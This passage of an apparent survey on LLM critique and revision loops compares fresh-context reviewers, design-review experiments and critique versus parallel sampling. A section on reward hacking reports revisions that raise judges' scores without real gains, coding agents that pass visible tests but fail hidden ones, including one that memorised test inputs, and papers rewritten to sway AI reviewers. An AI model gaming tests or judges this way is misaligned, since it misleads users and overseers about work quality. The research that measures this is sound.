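For the two smaller models, separating the judge from the solver made almost no difference as long as the judge still saw the reasoning, but removing the reasoning did. The largest model doesn't fit this pattern because it was already very lenient without the reasoning. These results suggest that what the context contains can matter more than whether the critic wrote it, although the earlier blind-spot experiments showed that labelling an error as the model's own text can also matter.

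The judges in this study had to give their verdicts without first working through the question. A critic that solved the problem before reading the trace might be harder to mislead, because it would have its own answer to compare. The study did not test this. It also collected only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether a trace helps a critic write more useful comments.

*HSRM* (2026) studied a critic trained to verify answers from the solver's internal states instead of its text. On MATH-500, the critic did better with states from the final answer alone than with states from the whole thinking trace. The solver computed the final-answer states after thinking, so they can carry information from the trace, and using them alone isn't quite the same as hiding it.

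### Cross-Context Review: a smaller result than first reported

The conversation behind a draft contains different information from a reasoning trace. It may include the user's requirements, rejected alternatives and the solver's justifications for its choices. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a reviewer does better without seeing the conversation.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each of these 30 pieces contained five planted errors, 150 in total. For example, one program counted Saturdays as working days, and one script credited a communication protocol to the wrong company. The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

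Song scored the reviews by precision, here the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and *recall*, the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Type of review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review in the same session | The full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
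| New session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The full conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

(Song calculated F1 separately for each piece before averaging, so the last column doesn't follow exactly from the two before it.)

The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). Its 1.5-point lead over a single review in the same session was not statistically significant (p = 0.26), nor was its larger lead over the new session with the request (p = 0.057).

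The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but its tests used only the first of the three runs. In that run, the fresh session scored 37.2% and a single same-session review scored 25.7%. In the second run, the fresh session scored 25.0% and the same-session review scored 28.6%, so the first version was also wrong to state that the ranking was the same in every run.

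Song excluded the third run after finding that 92% of the problem descriptions for the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. Song could not confirm that the model had written them. The same-session review also had its lowest F1 in that run, 19.4%. Including the run would make all three of the fresh session's leads significant, so the broader claim depends on unverified records.

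The remaining comparison does not isolate the effect of the conversation either. In the second same-session review, the reviewer could also see the first review, so the low score may have more to do with that earlier list of problems than with the conversation behind the draft. The same-session reviews were also in Korean, while the others were in English. The scoring program compared keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit.

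Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), gave the same 30 pieces to reviewer models from other developers, with or without the original request. Withholding the request raised F1 by 2.2 and 3.0 points for the two Gemini 2.5 models and lowered it by 0.2 points for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the pattern changes depending on how failed calls are treated.

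The planted errors that Song gives as examples are all visible in the work itself. A reviewer doesn't need the original request to see that Saturday is not a working day. The experiments could therefore show whether extra context distracts a reviewer, but the context had little chance to help.

### The Elephant-Goldfish study: errors that only the conversation reveals

Google's Elephant-Goldfish Model is a method for writing and reviewing software designs. A language model, the "elephant", develops the design with a person over a long conversation. A model that hasn't seen that conversation, the "goldfish", then reads the design in a new session. If the goldfish can explain the design, a new programmer probably can too, but the design may still describe the wrong system.

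Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, tested how much a reviewer misses without the conversation. The study used 47 public design documents, each with nine planted defects of three types:

- **Omitted decisions.** The developer and the model had agreed that tests must not write logs to disk, but the design only requires logging.
- **Conflicts with agreements.** They had agreed that pending chat commands expire after 60 seconds, but the design gives five minutes.
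- **Visible defects.** The design claims that the system emits ten events but lists twelve.

For each document, a model wrote a scripted conversation that stated every relevant agreement once, among seven or eight other agreements that the design respected. Claude Opus then reviewed each document three times with the conversation and three times without it, each time in a new session. Three judge models from different families decided whether a review had reported each defect.

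| Review | Omitted decisions found | Conflicts found | Visible defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, with the conversation | 94.8% | 98.3% | 87.5% |
| One reviewer, document only | 62.4% | 0.2% | 88.4% |
| Google's five-stage review, document only | 53.9% | 1.4% | 79.4% |

The 0.2% results from the study's design. Farrag had discarded any planted conflict that trial reviewers could find from the document alone, so the figure only confirms that the remaining conflicts were invisible without the conversation. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that the reviewer could find these conflicts once it could compare the document with the agreement.

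Omitted decisions had no such filter, so they better measure what the conversation adds. Some omissions leave clues. For example, a careful reader of a design that requires logging may ask how the tests avoid writing to disk. Others leave none, and without the conversation the reviewer missed 43 of the 141 omissions in all three attempts. With the conversation, it found those 43 in 110 of 129 attempts.

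The conversation did not measurably reduce detection of visible defects. After accounting for judging errors, the two conditions differed by 0.6 points, and the study ruled out a difference larger than about 4.5 points in either direction. This is evidence against the idea that a drafting conversation always distracts a reviewer from the text.

It is weaker evidence about persuasion, however, because the scripted conversations recorded the correct decisions and did not argue for the faulty passages. In a real session, the solver may have defended the five-minute limit at length before writing it into the design. The reviewer also had not written the document, although the prompt presented the conversation as its own earlier exchange.

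Real conversations are also often longer and messier than the main scripts, which were about 2,000 words long. With scripts of about 10,000 words for 15 of the documents, the reviewer still found 91.9% of the omitted decisions, but these longer scripts also stated each decision clearly and never reversed one.

The length of the context can separately affect how carefully a model checks its work. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning traces and had the model continue them with or without a long, unrelated text in the prompt. With the text, the model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens in 46% of cases, compared with 21% without it. It also used fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce a check. A long conversation might therefore make a critic less thorough even if nothing in it is misleading.

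### Does a five-stage review make up for the missing conversation?

Google's plugin divides the review into five stages: a first general review, a comprehension test, a technical critique, a second general review and a check of readiness for implementation. It then combines the findings into one report. Farrag compared this report with one ordinary review by the same model. In both cases, the model saw only the document.

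The five-stage review found 44.9% of all defects, compared with 50.4% for the single review, and took five times as long (about nine minutes instead of two). When conflicts, which neither review could detect, are excluded, the five-stage review found 66.7% and the single review 75.4%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the overall difference under an earlier judging procedure was small enough to be due to chance. The five-stage review showed no advantage under either procedure.

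The extra time might be better spent repeating the simple review. Three single reviews together found 54.4% of the defects in less time than one five-stage review. But they gave the developer about 69 findings to read, including duplicates, compared with 21 in the combined report.

These scores don't measure everything the five-stage process is meant to do. Its comprehension test produces a paraphrase of the design, which lets a developer see where a new reader had to guess. The plugin can also give reviewers source code and other reference material, which Farrag withheld. The result therefore shows that more review stages did not make up for missing information, but it doesn't show how the plugin performs with a full set of documents.

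### What happens in a complete loop?

The experiments so far measured whether a critic notices errors, not whether the solver's final answer improves. *VETR* (Ma, Ai and colleagues, 2026) measured the final result in a system that edits 3D scenes. The solver writes a program that changes a scene, and the critic compares the resulting image with a goal image. By default, the critic starts each review with an empty context, while the solver keeps a history of its recent work.

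The researchers changed one part of this arrangement at a time on 280 tasks. The table shows how much each change increased the final error on two measures, one based on the images' overall content and the other on their individual pixels.

| Change | Increase in content error | Increase in pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic share one memory | 12.7% | 23.7% |
| No visual critic | 6.6% | 28.2% |
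| Solver sees only its last three messages | 48.5% | 79.0% |

Sharing the memory hurt results about as much as removing the critic. This is the most direct evidence here that separate contexts can improve final results. It doesn't establish that the critic became biased, though, because a shared memory may also have changed what the solver saw. The last row shows that starting afresh helped only the critic, as the solver did much worse without most of its own history.

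The critic in *VETR* did not see the conversation, but it did see the goal image. Without that image, it could have described the scene but not judged whether the edit was what the user wanted.

Hiding the draft for only part of the review also reduces its influence and takes less compute. In Chain-of-Verification, the model reads its draft and writes questions about particular claims. It answers each question in a separate call that doesn't include the draft, then compares the answers with the draft. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* compared this method with ordinary self-checking in eight models.

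Averaged across the models, the share of wrong answers caught rose from 55% to 59%, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 11%. Results varied widely between models. The share of its own wrong answers that Qwen 14B caught rose from 21% to 52%, while the smallest Llama model caught fewer errors but raised far fewer false alarms. The method clearly improved the effect of correction on accuracy in two models, by about three points each, and clearly reduced it in one, by 3.7 points.

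Hiding the draft stops the model from copying a false formula, but separate answers can't help if the model doesn't know the relevant fact. When Polat and colleagues tried Chain-of-Verification on chemistry questions, the error rate for molecular formulas fell only from 21.7% to 18.8%, and the error rate for crystal symmetry rose from 5.8% to 6.0%.

Giving the critic a fresh context also leaves the failed draft in the solver's context, so the solver may still copy it even after a correct verdict. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), new attempts at the Game of 24 generally still had a similar structure to a wrong draft when the model had correctly recognised that the draft was wrong, although the Nemotron family of models did better.

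### A new session need not be an uninformed one

Besides the draft, the designer can give a fresh-context critic the original request, a list of agreements or a set of company rules, and still leave out the solver's arguments for its answer.

Some systems already withhold the earlier conversation from the critic. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a code-review system at the company GA technologies. Kleene starts three types of reviewer without that conversation. One sees only the source code, another can consult outside sources, and the third reads the relevant rules from the project's collection.

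Which information a critic needs depends on the error it is meant to find.

| Type of error | Example | What the critic needs besides the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Ten events claimed, twelve listed | Nothing |
| False statement | A protocol credited to the wrong company | Knowledge of the subject or a reliable source |
| Unmet requirement | A report without the summary the user asked for | The original request |
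| Conflict with an agreement | Five minutes instead of 60 seconds | The conversation or a record of its decisions |
| Omitted decision | No rule against writing to disk during tests | The same, though the draft may contain a clue |
| Breach of an unstated rule | A refund that company policy forbids | The policy |
| Faulty step behind a wrong answer | Toyota's arrival dated to 1958 | An independent answer, or the reasoning trace |

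*Veritas* (2026) builds verifiers for AI agents and gives them rules that the task doesn't state. Removing those rules lowered the verifiers' agreement score from 0.787 to 0.472 on τ²-bench, a set of dialogue tasks, but changed nothing on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks.

Omissions are especially easy to miss because there is no wrong sentence to find. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people saw a model's reasoning about moral situations, with or without a planted flaw. They reported an error in 69.0% of the traces with a contradiction, 39.4% of those with a missing step, and 15.5% of those without a flaw. Models given the same task also had more trouble with omissions, so a critic that sees the reasoning trace may still miss what it leaves out.

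Comparing several drafts doesn't reveal a requirement that all of them omit. *VeriHarness* (2026) therefore gives its verifier a set of checks, some written by people and others learned from earlier failures, that can catch these omissions.

More information can also make a critic too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that reviewers rejected correct programs when judging them against stated requirements. A critic with the full request may treat a harmless difference in approach as a violation, which raises the false-alarm rate f. Running the program, where possible, can test such complaints before the solver acts on them.

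A designer can give the critic the solver's evidence without its reasoning. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on a system of cooperating agents, argues that a verifier with the solver's full history is likely to adopt the solver's assumptions. It also warns that a verifier asked to solve the whole problem again may add new errors. The system's verifiers instead receive one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement the claim must meet.

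For a long conversation, the equivalent is a short record of decisions, which Farrag suggests as a cheaper alternative to the full text. A critic could use this record to check the 60-second limit without reading the solver's reasons for choosing five minutes. No experiment has shown how accurate these records would be, especially after requirements change. If the solver writes the record, it may leave out the same decision it left out of the design, so the user or a separate model should check the record against the conversation.

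## Can repeated revision please the critic without improving the answer?

A refinement loop can raise the critic's score in every round while the answer gets no better or gets worse. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system raises a measure of success without achieving what the measure is meant to track. Reward hacking during training changes the model's weights to fit a flawed reward, but a refinement loop changes only the text. Each revision starts from the last one, so features that the critic overrates can build up in the draft.

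### How score and quality come apart

Suppose an essay has a true quality of 60 out of 100, and the critic also scores it 60. In each round, the solver writes two revisions and the loop keeps the one with the higher score. One makes the best real improvement still available, which the critic scores correctly. The first improvement is worth 8 points, the second 4 and the third 2. The other revision makes the language more ornate, which lowers the quality by 1 point but raises the critic's score by 3.

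| Round | Revision kept | Critic's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (First draft) | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | Real improvement | 68 | 68 |
| 2 | Real improvement | 72 | 72 |
| 3 | Ornate language | 75 | 71 |
| 4 | Ornate language | 78 | 70 |
| 5 | Ornate language | 81 | 69 |

From the third round on, the best real improvement is worth only two points, so the ornate version wins every time. Quality peaks after two rounds, but the critic's score does not show this. Comparing the last draft with the first would not reveal the decline either, because quality is still up by nine points. A loop that keeps every revision can drift in the same way if the critic's comments recommend ornate language.

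Revision can raise a critic's score without improving the answer when the critic overrates something the solver can add. In one example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), an automated system revised a model's instructions so that the model's explanations used a judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge's pass rate for the explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. A critic that is equally generous to every draft does no harm because, as Wahi points out, adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of drafts unchanged.

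The critic can also apply a different standard to nearly the same text. If its context includes its earlier request for an improvement, it may raise the score whether or not the solver made that improvement. A fresh copy of the same critic, without the request in its context, would avoid this error but would still overrate ornate language.

### The 2024 essay experiment

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays for college applications. One copy of a model scored an essay from 1 to 10 on qualities such as style, depth and grammar, and suggested changes. Another copy revised it. Both copies had the scoring rubric. They ran this loop for five rounds, once with GPT-3.5 in both roles and once with GPT-4.

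A judge outside the loop, using the same model and instructions as the critic, also scored each version without seeing the earlier dialogue. Three people scored each version using the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop roughly agreed with the human scores on the original essays but rated the revised ones much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's scores levelled off. The paper plots these gaps but doesn't state their sizes. The judge's scores and the human scores both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation.

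The outside judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. If the essays had drifted towards something GPT-3.5 always overrates, the outside judge should have overrated them too. This suggests that much of the inflation came from the conversation.

Pan and colleagues also varied whether the judge and the solver were given one or three earlier rounds. When both were given the same number, there was a clear gap between the judge's scores and the human scores, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they were given different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing a context matters more than its length, and suggest that a shared context leads the two copies to misread the rubric in the same way. But with only 23 essays per setting, the experiment could have missed a moderate gap when the numbers differed.

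The effect was smaller with GPT-4. Its in-loop scores were still too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. This could be partly a ceiling effect. In one published example, GPT-4 already gave nearly every item 10 out of 10, which left no room for further inflation.

### Rubrics and learned judges in 2026

Newer experiments show that a rising score often reflects some real improvement. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven current models write projects and revise them twice against a visible rubric of 26 items. Every model also graded every other model's work and its own, and the average score from the grader inside the loop rose from 59% to 76%. The six models other than the writer gave the final projects 73% on average, compared with 65% for projects that the writers had revised without feedback.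 (In most runs, one of those six had been the loop's own grader.)

The table shows how each model's score for its own final projects differed from the average of the other six.

| Model | Own score minus the others' average |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +37 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −7 |

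The two best writers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, graded their own work more strictly than the other graders did. This comparison doesn't measure self-preference alone, because the models that overrated their own projects also tended to give everyone high scores.

Agreement among the graders does not show that a project is sound, however, because they all used the same rubric and could miss the same faults. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a high-scoring project, and only one of them, simulated data, affected the scores much. Small gains are also weak evidence of improvement, since 51% of the score changes in the third round were no larger than the differences between repeated gradings of the same project.

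Research papers are a harder case because reviewers have to judge their importance as well as their execution. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested five rounds of review and revision on 30 papers, 25 of which a machine-learning conference had rejected. The solver could change code and run new experiments. Scores rose from both the reviewer inside the loop and a separate AI reviewer whose comments the solver never saw. The revisions resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 in the underlying ideas, as one would expect if the loop was making real repairs and not just improving the prose.

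Two AI reviewers can share a bias. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) found that changes to presentation raised AI reviewers' scores even though the science stayed the same. But in *Review Arcade* (2026), Hatzel, Steindl and Strich found that revising papers to satisfy an AI reviewer raised the overall score for only 36% of 984 papers.

The order in which a judge compares versions can also create an apparent gain. *Reels-RSI* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites the instructions for making explainer videos. Its judge preferred the new version on all eight topics, mainly because it favoured whichever video was shown second. The new version won all 24 votes when it was shown second, but when it was shown first it won 8 of 12 on the topics used in the loop and 6 of 12 on topics held back for testing.

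#### When the answer gets worse for another reason

Repeated revision can also make an answer worse. In Kim (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted images of tables into web code, judged the result and revised it seven times. A program scored each version's similarity to the correct table from 0 to 1. On 476 financial tables, average similarity fell from 0.792 to 0.772. On 272 tables from other documents, the average barely changed, but about a quarter of the tables got worse.

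On the financial tables, choosing the version with the highest judge score did not beat keeping the first version. When Kim removed the judge's comments on 99 tables and just told the model to improve its work, the average loss was the same, so the comments were not the main cause of the decline. The model was apparently rewriting correct structures into the form it tends to produce. In another test without comments, telling the model to preserve the structure unless the image clearly contradicted it reduced the number of financial tables with severe losses from 17 to four, out of 476. Attributing a decline to the critic therefore requires a condition in which the solver revises without feedback.

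### Passing the visible tests

A program can also be an imperfect critic if its tests cover only part of the task. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and revise their code until it passed. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, a visible test might check one type of query, while a hidden test might combine several.

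Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's visible and hidden scores differed by about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. More search steps did not reliably close the gap, and in some settings the worst cases got worse.

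Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, which is too broad. As *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes, a program that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones may just be wrong. An honest attempt can contain a bug that the visible tests don't cover. Either way, the visible score overstates the program's quality.

### Do stronger models still show the effect?

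More capable models also please the critic without improving the answer, though often to a smaller degree. In SpecBench, they had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, but even the strongest models tested had some gap. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking in coding generally fell as models solved more problems, but showed no significant trend over time. The results do not rule out that the behaviour had moved to harder tasks.

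A stronger solver may also be better at satisfying a flawed critic, so improving only the solver could make the problem worse. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), rewriting papers raised AI review scores without real improvement, and GPT-5.4 raised them more than GPT-5.1 did. None of these newer studies repeats the essay experiment with human scores after every round, so they don't show whether a current model would inflate its scores as GPT-3.5 did.

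### What the remedies prevent and what they cost

One remedy is to give the judge a separate context that starts fresh each round, so it can't give credit for changes merely because it remembers requesting them. The outside judge in the essay experiment is the best evidence for this remedy. However, the judge then can't check whether the solver followed its earlier advice, and it may reverse that advice in the next round. In AppliedScientist, the reviewer had no memory, but the solver kept the full history and could at least notice such reversals.

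The judge still needs to see the whole task. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, used a program to measure the share of a task's constraints that each answer met. Feedback from a judge that had not seen the task lowered this share from 84% to 70%, and the loss grew with each round. The share was 87% when the solver was simply told to revise, and 90% when it was given an exact list of failures. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints lowered the share nearly as much as one that saw neither.

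Hiding the rubric from the solver makes it harder for the solver to tailor its answer to the rubric's exact wording. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge used a rubric to choose the needed improvements from a fixed list, then wrote its comments in a separate call without the rubric. After one revision, scores from an independent grader rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The solver can therefore benefit from comments without seeing the rubric, though the experiment doesn't show how much more it would have gained by seeing it.

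Hiding the criteria from the model can make its final answers much worse. In RefineBench, seeing the full checklist more than doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's final pass rate. When the criteria are simply the user's requirements, it is usually better to state them all and hide only some of the specific tests, as SpecBench does.

A final evaluator kept outside the loop can detect when the text drifts and allow the system to return an earlier draft, though it does not prevent the drift. In the worked example, an accurate outside evaluator would choose the draft from round 2. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a simple warning rule for loops that revise a model's instructions. The system raises an alert when the pass rate rises on the cases used for revision but not on held-out cases.

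The outside evaluator should use a different method as well as different cases. In an early version of Wahi's system, a revision replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could not read the judge's output, so it gave everything a default score of 3 out of 5, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The same program would probably have made the same mistake on held-out cases.

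Using another language model as the evaluator may not be enough either. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen3 models against their own judgments. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. When judges from three model families all had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the resulting errors. The training changed the models' weights, so this figure may not apply to ordinary refinement, but it shows that different models can accept the same convincing mistakes. A human expert or a program with hidden tests gives more independent evidence.

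The drawback of an outside evaluation is that the designer can't share its findings with the solver. Once the solver receives them, the evaluator becomes another critic in the loop, and the designer needs new held-out cases. Repeatedly choosing drafts by the evaluator's score also weakens its independence.

**Running fewer rounds** gives the text less time to drift, and the later rounds often add little. In Alexander's experiment, the first revision raised the average score by 13 points and the second by 5. But a low limit doesn't prevent all the harm from a bad loop, since 44% of the decline on Kim's financial tables came in the first revision. When the critic is reliable, a low limit can also end the loop before the answer is right. In the exact-length tasks described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed most of the time if the loop had stopped after one revision.

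## Is critique a better use of compute than more attempts?

A loop of critique and revision calls the model several times, and the same calls could have produced several independent answers. Critique is therefore worthwhile only if it beats other uses of the same compute, not just the first draft. Published comparisons disagree about whether it does, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure compute.

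### What a fair comparison counts

A first draft followed by three rounds of critique and revision takes seven calls, one for the draft and two for each round. The obvious baseline is a majority vote over seven independent answers. However, the number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, because a critique may be much shorter than a solution, while each call in the loop reads more text than the one before.

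Suppose the question is 200 tokens long, each solution 500 and each critique 150, and every call reads the full history. The first critique then reads 700 tokens and the last revision reads 2,150. In total, the loop writes 2,450 tokens and reads 8,750. An independent answer writes 500 tokens and reads only the question. The table shows how many independent answers would use the same compute as the loop under four ways of counting.

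| What counts as cost | Three rounds of critique | One independent answer | Answers for the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Tokens written | 2,450 | 500 | 4.9 |
| Tokens written, plus a fifth of those read | 4,200 | 540 | 7.8 |
| All tokens | 11,200 | 700 | 16 |

The number of tokens read grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, so going from three rounds to six would raise it from 8,750 to 29,000. Passing on only the latest draft and critique would cut the three-round figure to 4,850. The price per token also depends on the model, and a small critic often does nearly as well as a large one.

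A loop can use less compute than a vote and still take several times as long, because each call has to wait for the previous one. Independent answers can be generated in parallel, so the user waits for about 500 tokens, compared with all 2,450 in the loop.

### Small models: the vote wins

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ran the comparison on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Mirzaei drew 16 independent answers to every question, then calculated the accuracy of voting over different numbers of them and how many tokens each vote used. Mirzaei used the resulting curve to estimate how accurate voting would be with the same number of tokens as the method under test. No method had access to the correct answers.

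Self-Refine's seven calls generated as many tokens as 4.8 to 6.4 independent answers, depending on the model and test.

| Model | Test | Single answer | Self-Refine, three rounds | Vote with the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B | GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
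| 7B | MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine used six extra calls and had exactly the same accuracy as a single answer. It is more likely that the models rarely changed their answers than that corrections and new errors cancelled out five times.

Mirzaei made 36 such comparisons across seven methods. No method was significantly better than the vote, and ten comparisons were significantly worse after a correction for testing several methods in each setting. Only two of the ten remained significant after a stricter correction across all 36. A version of Reflexion that always made three further attempts trailed the vote by 4.2 to 10.1 points.

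Another experiment suggests that the main weakness is the models' judgement. Each model wrote eight answers and chose the best, and Mirzaei compared its choice with the most common answer among the eight. For the two smaller models, the most common answer scored 5.3 to 17.3 points higher. For the 7B model, the difference was two points or less, which could be chance. But when the 7B model's choice differed from the most common answer and exactly one of them was right, the most common answer was right at least two thirds of the time. The gap was smaller for the 7B model because it chose the most common answer more often.

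On MATH-500, a limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut off some solutions before the final answer, which hurts a method with one answer more than a vote among several. On the questions that every method finished, the 7B model's deficit with Self-Refine shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. No solutions were cut off on GSM8K. Counting only generated tokens, on the other hand, favours critique, because the vote uses so few input tokens.

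### Reasoning models: later rounds explore less

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared parallel and sequential answers from Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the parallel method took a majority vote. On 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, it chose the program that passed the most tests, which included public tests and similar ones that a model had written. The sequential method ran for up to eight rounds, and in each round the model received either the latest solution or all the earlier ones.

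Parallel sampling did better on both tasks. On mathematics, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems in its answer and fix them. On code, the two prompts did about equally well.

The researchers then tested three explanations for the gap:

- **Combining answers.** The parallel method combines several answers, while the sequential method normally returns the last one. Applying the same majority vote to the sequential answers did not raise their accuracy. On code, choosing the best program from the whole sequence helped, because some correct programs had been spoiled in later rounds, but parallel sampling stayed ahead.
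- **Longer prompts.** To see whether length alone does harm, the researchers put unrelated code in front of each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% without it and 63.2% with about 32,000 tokens of it.
- **Less exploration.** Sequential solutions resembled one another more than parallel ones did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs, the average similarity was 0.88 in parallel and 0.96 in sequence, on a scale where 1 means the same direction in an embedding model's space.

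The third explanation fits best. In one AIME example, Qwen3 14B's seventh and eighth solutions used the same faulty shortcut and gave the same answer, 147 instead of 735. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned the same program in rounds five, seven and eight of one problem, although it kept receiving the error from a failed test.

However, the comparison gave both methods the same number of solutions, not the same number of tokens. The sequential method used fewer tokens per round because the models' reasoning was much shorter once they had an earlier solution to read, averaging fewer than 2,000 tokens in some conditions. The experiment therefore does not show which method does better when both generate the same number of tokens.

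### Two results in favour of sequential work

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion with five open models. They compared three, six or nine independent answers with the same number of consecutive steps. In the sequential version, they prompted the model to continue its analysis, review its earlier reasoning and look for gaps or errors. The sequential version did better in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. The table shows the results for six answers or steps.

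| Model | AIME 2025, sequential | AIME 2025, parallel | GPQA, sequential | GPQA, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 60.0% | 46.7% | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 60.0% | 53.3% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 66.7% | 30.0% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 76.7% | 30.0% | 80.3% | 68.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 63.3% | 43.3% | 74.8% | 73.7% |

(Some GPT-OSS figures are uncertain. Another table in the paper gives GPT-OSS 20B no more than 50.0% for the sequential result on AIME 2025.)

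Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, combined critique with multiple attempts. Their system writes eight independent solutions and puts each through four rounds, in which the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. A majority vote over the eight final versions decides the answer. The researchers also ran the system without the critique, so the correction step received only the solution.

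| Model | Test | Vote over eight answers | Refined without critique | Refined with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH-500 | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | AMC | 17.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | MATH-500 | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | AMC | 60.0% | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | OlympiadBench | 39.5% | 44.9% | 47.2% |

(AMC and OlympiadBench are sets of competition problems.)

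The full system makes 104 calls per question, against eight for the vote. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the budgets are not equal. If a vote over eight answers uses eight times as much compute as a single answer, their figures imply that refinement used about six to 34 times as much compute as the vote, depending on the model.

### Why the results disagree

The four studies held different things equal.

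| Study | Models | Equal for both sides | Separate written critique | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzaei | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B | Tokens generated | Yes, in Self-Refine | Parallel |
| Gu and colleagues | Reasoning models | Number of solutions | No | Parallel |
| Sharma and Chopra | Larger open models | Token limit per call | No | Sequential |
| Bilal and colleagues | Models of 1.5B to 8B | Number of starting solutions | Yes | Sequential |

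Only Mirzaei matched the methods by the number of tokens they generated. Sharma and Chopra limited every call to 4,096 tokens, which may have favoured sequential methods, because a parallel answer that reaches the limit stops unfinished, while a sequential one can continue in the next step. Their parallel scores on AIME 2025 look low. Qwen3 235B reached 30.0% with six parallel answers, while the much smaller Qwen3 32B solved 70.7% of the same problems in one attempt when Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) allowed it 64,000 tokens in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*.

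Cut-off answers are a plausible but unproven explanation. Sharma and Chopra's efficiency figures imply that six answers used only about 4,300 tokens in total, although the accuracies in that table don't match their main results. In another test, they forced Qwen3 30B to use its whole budget on GPQA, and sequential work still led by 6.6 to 8.9 points at budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

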